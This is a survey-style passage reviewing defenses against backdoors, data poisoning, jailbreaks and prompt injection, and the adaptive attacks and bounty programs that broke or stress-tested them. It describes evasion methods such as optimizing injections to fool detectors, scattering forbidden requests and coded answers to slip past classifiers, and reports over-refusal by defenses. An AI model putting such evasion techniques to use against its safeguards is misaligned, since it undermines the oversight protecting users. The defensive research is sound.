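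In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) compared the internal activity of cleaned models with that of the original backdoored ones. The parts that had responded to the trigger still behaved much the same, even where the trigger no longer changed the answer. They then searched for a small change to the trigger that would make it work again, altering each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. The table shows average success rates on CIFAR-10 across seven kinds of backdoor, which succeeded 98% of the time before cleaning.

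| Removal method | Original trigger | Adjusted trigger, white-box | Adjusted trigger, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57% | 98% | 72% |
| NAD | 29% | 97% | 54% |
| i-BAU | 7% | 85% | 60% |
| FT-SAM | 4% | 96% | 75% |
| SAU | 2% | 91% | 43% |
| FST | 2% | 96% | 55% |

These numbers overstate how much of the backdoors survived cleaning. A change of 5% per pixel is larger than the usual 8/255 (about 3%) limit for adversarial examples, and it is enough to fool most clean models, meaning those that never had a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues ran the same search on clean models. With CIFAR-10 and the same network design, it succeeded 85% of the time in the white-box setting, compared with 94% on cleaned models, and 57% compared with 60% in the black-box setting. Most of the effect on CIFAR-10 therefore did not come from leftover backdoors. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more categories,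 the white-box rates were 40% for clean models and 71% for cleaned ones, which is better evidence that part of the backdoors remained.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used a test that separates the two explanations more clearly. They retrained cleaned models for five passes over 1,000 pictures, only a few of which contained the trigger. A model that had never had the backdoor didn't learn it from so little exposure. Models cleaned by each of the published methods relearned it quickly, and the attack's success rate returned to about 82% and 85% for two of the best methods. They also cleaned some models using the real trigger with correct labels. These models resisted relearning, so thorough removal is possible, though defenders rarely know the trigger.

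These results refute a claim to have removed the backdoor, but not the narrower claim that the original trigger stops working, because in the retraining test the attacker has to change the model's weights. The difference matters in practice because people often train a cleaned model further on their own data, and an attacker may have access to some of that data.

Researchers have since started to run such tests on their own defenses. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that attempts to reactivate backdoors treated with its method succeeded less than half the time in 50% of the scenarios tested. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) finds that in a model that handles pictures and text, backdoors treated with older methods return after training on as few as 50 poisoned samples, while its own method remains effective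 for longer.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) describes a defense that suppresses backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to customize a large model. Unusually, it also reports how easily the backdoor returns. Cleaning the adapter reduced the trigger's success rate to 0%, but one training pass over five poisoned examples raised it to 100%. The same training left the rate at 0% in a model that had never had the backdoor.

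### How researchers test backdoor defenses

These retests cover only a small part of the literature. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025. All but two came from nine leading conferences in AI and computer security.

The review's main finding is that researchers mostly test defenses on easy problems and against old attacks. More than 73% of the defenses were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. The two most common test attacks date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common from 2021. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how stealthy the attacks were, although many defenses work by spotting something unusual. About 5% reported how long the defense takes to run. Openness was better, with about 80% of papers providing code.

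About 58% of the surveyed papers considered an adaptive attacker, 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. This doesn't fit the survey's introduction, which says that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know about them. The survey also says in one place that 73% of defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and in another that 73% were tested *only* on those two, which is a much stronger claim.

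The 58% is best read as an upper limit on the share of papers that tested their defenses well, because a paper can consider an adaptive attacker by briefly running one modified attack, and the survey didn't grade how hard the authors tried. Abad and colleagues say that considering such an attacker isn't enough to show that a defense works, as the 2020 retest by Tramèr and colleagues had already shown.

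Abad and colleagues then ran a set of representative defenses themselves. They give the number of defenses as 16 in one place and 15 in another, probably because their list puts two names on one line. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 categories) and ImageNet, with four network designs, five published attacks and several amounts of poison. They report more than 3,000 experiments, of which 2,798 ran successfully, and these took over 170 days of computing time.

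Metasift was the only defense that worked on ImageNet. It held the attack success rate to 1% or less while the classifier kept 66% to 80% accuracy. All the others failed to stop the backdoor, destroyed the classifier's accuracy or didn't finish. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced accuracy to between 9% and 13%. PDB and NAD did best on the smaller datasets. On MNIST, PDB kept accuracy near 99% with attack success below 10%. On ImageNet, PDB didn't finish within the ten hours allowed, and NAD destroyed the classifier's accuracy.

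Results also varied between runs of the same test. When Abad and colleagues ran one CIFAR-100 test ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of the defenses. A good result reported from a single run may therefore be due to luck.

The retest ran every defense with its default settings, which Abad and colleagues say probably made some of them look worse than they are. But all five attacks were static, which made the test easier, and most defenses still failed on ImageNet. Because the attacks were static, a good score in this retest doesn't earn a defense the grade of "standing".

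### Certificates based on voting

Some defenses come with a proof that a limited amount of poison can't change the model's answer. A common way to get one is to divide the training data into separate parts, train one classifier on each and combine their predictions by vote. The developer assigns each example to a part by a fixed rule that looks only at that example, so adding one example changes only one part. If training always gives the same result on the same data, one poisoned example can change at most one vote.

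Suppose the leading label has *n*_A votes and the runner-up has *n*_B. Each poisoned example can at worst move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The answer is therefore safe against *r* added examples as long as

*n*_A − *n*_B > 2*r*

For example, suppose 100 classifiers vote on a picture, with 62 for "dog", 30 for "cat" and 8 for other labels. If an attacker adds 15 poisoned examples and each one flips a vote from "dog" to "cat", "dog" still wins 47 to 45. A sixteenth would produce a tie at 46, so the certificate for this picture covers 15 added examples. It covers only 7 altered examples, because altering an example counts as deleting it from one part of the training data and adding a new one to another, which can change two votes.

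This argument doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so bunching poisoned examples together or disguising a trigger doesn't help the attacker. It also applies to pictures that contain a trigger. But each certificate covers only one answer, and a picture gets little or no protection when the vote on it is close. The certificate guarantees only that the poison didn't determine the answer, which may still be wrong.

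The main drawback is lower accuracy. If a developer splits 50,000 pictures into 100 parts, each classifier learns from only 500. Using fewer parts makes each classifier more accurate, but it also reduces the number of votes, so the largest possible gap in votes is smaller.

### Language models

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents, containing about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), were enough to poison the largest language model they trained. Research on poisoning had usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be 260 million tokens. Under that assumption, the enormous size of their training sets had long given developers of language models a reason to worry less about poisoning.

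Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Its success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

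This undermines the assumption that clean data dilutes poison. It is also a problem for filters that discard a fixed share of the data. Removing the most unusual 5% of 100 million documents means discarding five million to catch 250, and it works only if those 250 are among the most unusual. Methods that look for a cluster of poisoned examples have a smaller one to find relative to the rest of the data. But small amounts of poison can still be detected. When Qi and colleagues ran an ordinary blended attack with only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE found 84% of them. Souly and colleagues didn't test any filters, so their results show that a small amount of poison can be enough for an attack, but not whether it would get past a filter.

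*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tests whether text planted on a wide range of web pages survives crawling, extraction and quality filtering and ends up in training data. Earlier studies looked at a few sources that make up a small part of such data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical training set. That is more than a thousand times the share they needed to poison their largest model.

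Because a poisoning attack needs a constant number of documents, the protection a developer needs from voting-based certificates doesn't grow with the training set, but that number is still far too large for current practice. To certify an answer against 250 added documents, the leading answer must beat the runner-up by more than 500 votes. Even if all the models agreed, a developer would have to train at least 501 of them separately, each on about 0.2% of the data.

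Later training might remove a backdoor without any special defense. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly faded as training continued on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text. They didn't test whether backdoors planted early survive full safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

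Defenses that check a user's message for a trigger work only if the trigger is in that message. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes a backdoor for chat models in which the trigger comes from the model's own earlier answers. Once the trigger is in the conversation, the model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. Four published defenses barely reduced the attack's success rate, which stayed at or near 100% in almost every test on two of the models, Mistral and Gemma. The paper attributes the defenses' poor performance to their focus on oddities in the input.

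## 2023 to 2026: published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection

Anyone can attempt a jailbreak through a chat window, or a prompt injection by emailing someone who has an AI assistant, without access to the model's training data. Since 2023, researchers have published many defenses against both, and have mostly tested them on attacks that already existed.

### The first defenses and their tests

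The simplest defenses add words to the prompt. Developers tell the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads, put markers around that material, or repeat the user's request after it. Other defenses alter the input before it reaches the model, use a second model to check it for attacks, or fine-tune the main model on known attacks.

Researchers developed many of the early defenses in response to one attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request and uses the model's gradient to choose tokens that make the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing. This resembles the gradient attack on images, but tokens can't change in tiny steps, so GCG has to try many substitutions. Nasr and colleagues note that a standard run takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of only 20 tokens. They think the computation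 required helps explain why researchers usually reuse fixed sets of old attacks, or run a general-purpose attack with little compute.

GCG strings tend to look like gibberish, and some defenses rely on this. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model and rejects anything too strange. Another defense, SmoothLLM, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. If the changes disrupt the attack in any one copy with probability α, the chance that they disrupt it in at least half of *N* copies is

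Σ C(*N*, *t*) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over *t* from *N*/2 to *N*

SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. If the changes have a 70% chance of breaking the attack in each copy, a vote over ten copies stops it 95% of the time. If that chance is only 5%, the vote stops it less than 0.01% of the time. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that small character changes usually break. GCG strings are fragile in this way, and in SmoothLLM's original tests their success rate fell below 1% when the defense changed 10% of the characters.

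Jailbreaks written in ordinary language don't depend on exact spelling. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 such prompts from public sources and tested them on six open models. Four of the models refused all 100 without any defense. Averaged across the six models, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defense and 10.7% to 16.0% of the time with each of five defenses, including SmoothLLM. The perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts.

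Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defenses can make a model less safe, because SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. This conclusion is doubtful, because the rate on the same model fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity filter, even though the filter had blocked nothing. The figures can evidently shift by more than ten points for reasons unrelated to the defense. The finding that none of the five defenses helped much is better supported. It doesn't refute SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee, which covers only attacks that a limited number of character changes can disrupt, but it does mean the guarantee is irrelevant to many of the jailbreaks people actually use.

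### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this dependence on particular attacks. They reasoned that a forbidden request can be phrased in endless ways, but the model has to pass through similar internal states whenever it produces a harmful answer. So they trained models to leave those states.

The training uses a set of harmful answers and a set of ordinary conversations. Let *h* be the original model's internal activity on a piece of text and *h′* the retrained model's activity on the same text. Training minimizes

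*c*₁ · max(0, cos(*h*, *h′*)) on harmful text + *c*₂ · ‖*h* − *h′*‖ on ordinary text

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term therefore pushes the model away from its old activity on harmful text, which usually makes it produce nonsense or refuse. The second term keeps its activity on ordinary text unchanged. The weight *c*₁ starts high and falls during training, while *c*₂ rises from zero.

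On Meta's Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across ten tests, nine of which used attacks. Cygnet, a version with further controls on the model's internal activity, averaged 0.8%. Scores on general ability tests barely changed. Zou and colleagues described the method as highly robust, even against powerful attacks not used in training.

Zou and colleagues reported that an embedding attack on circuit breakers succeeded only 9.6% of the time. This should have raised suspicion, because the attacker directly sets the numbers that represent words inside the model, and someone with that much freedom should almost always succeed. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler made three changes to the attack in 2024 and reached 100% on both of the released models. The attack requires access to the model's weights,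 and Zou and colleagues called this threat model unrealistically strong, but they had presented their result against it as evidence of robustness. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% against circuit breakers using only text, so the defense counts as broken.

The defense also reduced the models' usefulness more than the ability tests suggested. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post published in July 2024, days after the models' release, found that the refusal rate had risen from 4% to 38.5% on a large set of benchmark prompts that sound risky but are harmless. The rate on everyday requests is probably lower.

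### Human testers, 2024

Most of these tests gave the attacker a single message, whereas real users can keep talking. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to hold conversations with four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The testers could use only a chat window. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three testers in turn had 30 minutes each to get a harmful answer. An attack counted as successful only if a human reviewer and a language model both judged the answer harmful.

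Besides circuit breakers and Cygnet, the defenses included LAT, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activity, and DERTA, which trains it on what its answers should look like. The table shows success rates.

| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
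| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (its developers' tests) | 0% (its developers' tests) | 70.4% |

The successful conversations took between 13 and 17 minutes on average, and Li and colleagues released 537 of them. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than plain circuit breakers, but people found it easier to jailbreak. The automated attack results therefore didn't show which of the two defenses would better resist people.

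The testers also attacked a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. They recovered answers to 51.2% of 43 questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks together.

Li and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the gap between human testers and automated attacks. The testers could send several messages, and sometimes a second or third person tried after the first. But an ordinary group of users could do the same.

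### Eight prompt-injection defenses, early 2025

Research on prompt injection had the same weakness. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses on agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or payment systems. The injected text was meant to make the agent take a harmful action or send private data to the attacker. Success is easier to measure here than in a jailbreak, because the agent either issues the command or doesn't.

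Three of the defenses detect attacks, four change the prompt or the injected text, and one fine-tunes the model. Zhan and colleagues used white-box access to optimize a string of tokens for each defense in each test case. Against the detectors, the string had to do two things at once, so they minimized a combined loss:

*L* = *w* · *L*_attack + (1 − *w*) · *L*_detect

*L*_attack is low when the agent is likely to obey, *L*_detect is low when the detector is likely to flag nothing, and *w* sets the balance between the two. Carlini and Wagner had defeated image detectors in much the same way in 2017.

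One detector, a small model fine-tuned to recognize injections, caught 61% of the ordinary attacks. It caught 1% of the optimized attacks on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and 10% on one built on Llama-3-8B. Another defense paraphrases outside text to scramble any optimized string. On the Llama agent, a string optimized without regard to this defense worked 8% of the time, while one designed to survive the paraphrasing worked 54% of the time.

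All eight defenses failed in more than half of the cases on every agent tested. The attack optimized for a defense usually succeeded against it more often than attacks optimized for other defenses, so testing them all with one general-purpose attack would have made several look better than they were.

These results come from only 100 test cases and two small models, and real attackers rarely have white-box access to someone else's assistant. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense alone, although developers can combine them. The success rates without a defense, 56% for the Vicuna agent and 9% for the Llama agent, are for ordinary injections. The rates for optimized attacks on defended agents are higher mainly because the attack is stronger, so they don't show that the defenses do harm.

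### Twelve defenses, late 2025

Nasr and colleagues released the largest retest so far, covering twelve defenses, in October 2025 and later presented it at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference. The fourteen authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Two of them were partly testing their own work, since Chawin Sitawarin co-authored StruQ and Sander Schulhoff wrote the guide to prompt sandwiching.

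Most of the automated attacks used one language model to attack another. In one method, a model without safety training wrote an attack, received the response and a score, and tried again, up to five times per session. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the attacking model to favor attacks that worked. This model also received the methodology section of the paper on the defense it was attacking. In the other main method, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising attacks from earlier rounds, a second model graded the results from 1 to 10, and the search ended after at most 800 queries.

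Such attacks can score well without defeating the defense. StruQ is meant to stop injected text from making a model print a chosen phrase. When tested against it, the attacking model learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score but gave no information about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the attacks scored as successful by hand.

**Prompt wording.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both are based on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. The successful attacks presented the harmful action as a necessary step in that task, so emphasizing the task didn't help. RPO uses optimization to find a protective prompt that blocks known jailbreaks, but new jailbreaks got past it 98% of the time.

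**Training on known attacks.** Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all rely on a model generalizing from the examples in its training. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, often by imitating messages from the system's operator. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, fixed attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, while attacks found by search succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with the early failures of adversarial training on images. Mądry and colleagues got lasting results on images by generating new attacks against the model throughout training. Circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign didn't do this to the same extent.

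Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that use a separate model to screen text. The search found injections that read like routine office notes. A filter can't block these without also blocking many real notes.

Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden key to repeat while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure to repeat the key as a sign of an attack. Its paper reported that it missed almost no attacks. A later attack left the model able to repeat the key but redefined its main task, and the model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defense. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions both times, MELON infers that outside text prompted them. A search-based attack with no information about how MELON works succeeded against it 76%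 of the time on the model Llama-3.3-70B. Given that information, the search found injections that take effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

The next table gives AgentDojo results for the seven defenses that can be added to any model. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent still finishes when nobody is attacking it.

| Defense | Tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Static attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search attack (GPT-5 Mini) |
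|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini with no defense, the static attack never worked, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. A researcher who tested any of these defenses on that model with only the static attack would have reported perfect protection.

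PIGuard did best on Gemini, stopping 29% of the attacks, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent could finish. PromptGuard had almost no effect on the agent's ordinary tasks, but it also stopped almost no attacks.

Nasr and colleagues write that defenses based on prompt wording add no robustness. That fits their results on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting still helped, cutting the attack success rate from 75% to 47% with no loss of ordinary performance. They expect that a larger search for attacks would close such gaps, but they didn't test this. It is plausible, because they ran the search only once per scenario and its results vary a lot between runs.

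The attackers' large budgets hardly mattered for many of the attacks, so they are only a partial objection to this study. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 14 queries to get past spotlighting or sandwiching and 20 to 46 for the other defenses in the table.

The study's scores also don't show which of the twelve defenses is best, because Nasr and colleagues picked whichever attack seemed most promising for each defense and mostly kept the benchmark from its original paper. They had little choice about the attacks. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Black-box, Adaptive, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful, Applicable... Attacks Are All You Need* that jailbreak research still has no standard attack as dependable as AutoAttack is for image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues also chose the defenses to cover a range of techniques rather than at random.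 They left out defenses that commit an agent to a plan before it reads any outside text, because the study's attacks would have failed by design in most of the scenarios.

### Human attackers and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Each challenge combined an ordinary task for an agent with a harmful action the contestant had to trigger. Contestants wrote the injected text, watched what the agent did and tried again. Although the organizers didn't tell them whether a defense was running, the contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

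Most individual attempts failed, though. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. At those rates, an attacker needs about nine tries on average without MELON and 250 with it, which matters if someone is likely to notice the failed attempts. Other comparisons from the contest are hard to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. PromptGuard can only block text, so it shouldn't help attackers. The difference probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how often they resubmitted attacks that worked.

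In 29 scenarios, both the contestants and the automated search attacked the same defended agent. At least one contestant succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. A fairer conclusion is that a large group of people beats one run of the search, and that the search is about as good as a dedicated individual.

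The group result still matters most when testing a defense, because a public product faces a large group of attackers. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own defenses by hand and make it easy for others to try too.

### JBShield and its replacement, 2026

JBShield, a more recent defense, tries to detect jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. It uses that activity to score how harmful a prompt appears and how much it resembles known jailbreaks, and flags the prompt only if both scores are high. Its paper reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama-3-8B, even against versions of GCG adapted to the defense. But the paper didn't describe the adapted attack in detail, and Derya and Sunar could find no public code for it, so they built their own.

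The first version of the attack was designed only to stop the model from refusing, and JBShield caught nearly all of the resulting prompts. The attack's best setting succeeded 6.1% of the time. The second version added a term that lowers the harmfulness score. JBShield flags a prompt only if both the harmfulness score and one other score are high, so it flagged almost none of the new prompts, even though the other score stayed high for all of them. This version succeeded up to 53.4% of the time with JBShield's standard calibration. JBShield can also adjust the model's internal activity to steer it back toward refusing, and with that feature on, the attack succeeded up to 30.7% of the time.

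These percentages leave out requests for which the program failed to produce a candidate attack. The combined attack's 53.4% is based on 88 candidates for 100 requests, so it worked on 47 of the 100. A simpler attack that only lowered the harmfulness score had a 50% success rate, but with 94 candidates, so it also worked on 47. The combined attack wasn't really stronger. Both attacks succeeded far more often than the 0% reported in JBShield's paper.

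Derya and Sunar used what they had learned to design a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). Their attack had left traces in layers of the network that JBShield doesn't check. RTV therefore measures how strongly the model leans toward refusing at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives a list of 15 numbers, **f**. It then calculates how unusual the list is:

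*d* = √((**f** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**f** − **μ**))

Here **μ** is the average list for a group of normal prompts, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers usually vary together. RTV computes this distance from a prompt to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of plainly harmful ones, which the model can refuse by itself. If the prompt is far from both groups, RTV flags it as a jailbreak.

RTV caught all 164 prompts designed to beat JBShield. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to the attacker's two conflicting aims, because stopping the model from refusing pushes the 15 numbers away from those of a harmless prompt.

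This is a better test than most new defenses get, but there are reasons for caution. The attack had a setting for how much weight to give to avoiding detection. The lowest of the five values tried on a sample of 20 prompts worked best, so an even lower one might have worked better. All the tests used a single model. RTV's perfect detection score came with a 5% false alarm rate. When Derya and Sunar reduced that rate to 1%, RTV caught only 81% of the same prompts.

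RTV is also worse than JBShield against some older attacks. It caught 58% of the jailbreaks from PAIR, a program that writes them in fluent English, while JBShield caught 77%. Derya and Sunar suggest that the model represents fluent jailbreaks too much like harmless prompts for this kind of detector to separate the two reliably. RTV's resistance to adaptive attacks counts as untested until someone other than Derya and Sunar attacks it.

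## 2025 to 2026: safeguards judged by the cost of breaking them

Companies that sell access to language models can't wait for an unbreakable defense, so they rely on safeguards, which are defenses running in a deployed product, usually several at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, so the company tries to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most forbidden requests in some area, such as biological weapons, though researchers differ on what counts as "most".

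Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defense secure if a few days of computing can break it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is closer to the companies' position. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay easy, widespread misuse, giving society time to prepare.

Which view is right depends on who is attacking, what happens to them after a failed attempt, and how well anyone can measure the effort an attack takes.

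### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed measurements for its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) introduced them to stop people without scientific training from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore focused more on universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions, than on single leaked answers.

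The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain the properties of household chemicals but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for each rule. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and combines them with known jailbreak techniques.

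Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's prompt. The other updates its estimate of the answer's harmfulness after each token the model generates, and cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. The company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

### The 2025 bounty program

Several defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke had also been trained on known attacks, so this training alone was no reason for confidence. But Anthropic also tested its system by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten set questions. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and told them how the system worked. An answer counted if a language model, using a checklist for each question, judged that it contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give.

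Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to match checklist items. One report seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm.

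However, the system that withstood the bounty participants' attacks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and needed 23.7% more computation. Bounty participants never attacked this version, so in January 2025 Anthropic had not yet shown that a practical system could withstand human attackers. Sharma and colleagues tested the new version on a fixed set of jailbreaks, some of them designed to get past classifiers, and it blocked 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone.

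### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed this gap by running bounty programs on practical systems. They began with the original design and found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request across harmless-looking text, or have the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to a classifier reading only the answer. These attacks also made the model less capable, with Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions falling from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not reassured by this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces capability less.

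They solved this with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It cost about 50% more to run than the original pair, so they tried a cascade, in which a small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious conversations to a larger one.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's own internal activity. If *h* is that activity at a given token, the probe's score is **w**ᵀ*h* + *b*, where training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*. This costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute *h* anyway. When the score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also reads the conversation, and the system combines their scores:

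final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes. The whole system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

Participants in these programs had eight questions to answer. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The ranges in the last column are standard 95% confidence intervals for counts of rare events.

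| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

Cunningham and colleagues say the exchange classifier had 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per query than the original pair, though their counts give 2.1. Both figures depend on just two vulnerabilities found in the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the fifteen discoveries about 25% of the time, given the number of queries each system received. The final system's single vulnerability is even weaker evidence that it improved on the cascade.

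Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original pair. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the newer systems' favor less than 5% of the time, so they are probably harder to break. But Anthropic also changed the program for the cascade and the final system, replacing four of the eight questions, giving participants practice questions and changing the rewards. The calculation also treats every query as a separate chance of success, although one person may send thousands of queries while developing a single idea.

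Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. This total shows how thorough the test was, but it doesn't measure how much effort a successful attack takes. The person who found the one serious vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade either. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result therefore depended partly on who took part. The same could be true of the result for the final system, which received about a third as many queries as the cascade. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

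The improvement for ordinary users is also smaller than the published comparison suggests. Anthropic ran the final system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, a low rate of one in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the original pair refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than 0.04%. The final system's clearest advantage over these is that it needs less computation.

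### How long the UK's testers take

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its best-known measurement compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to get the first to answer forbidden biology questions and more than seven hours for the second, a roughly 40-fold increase.

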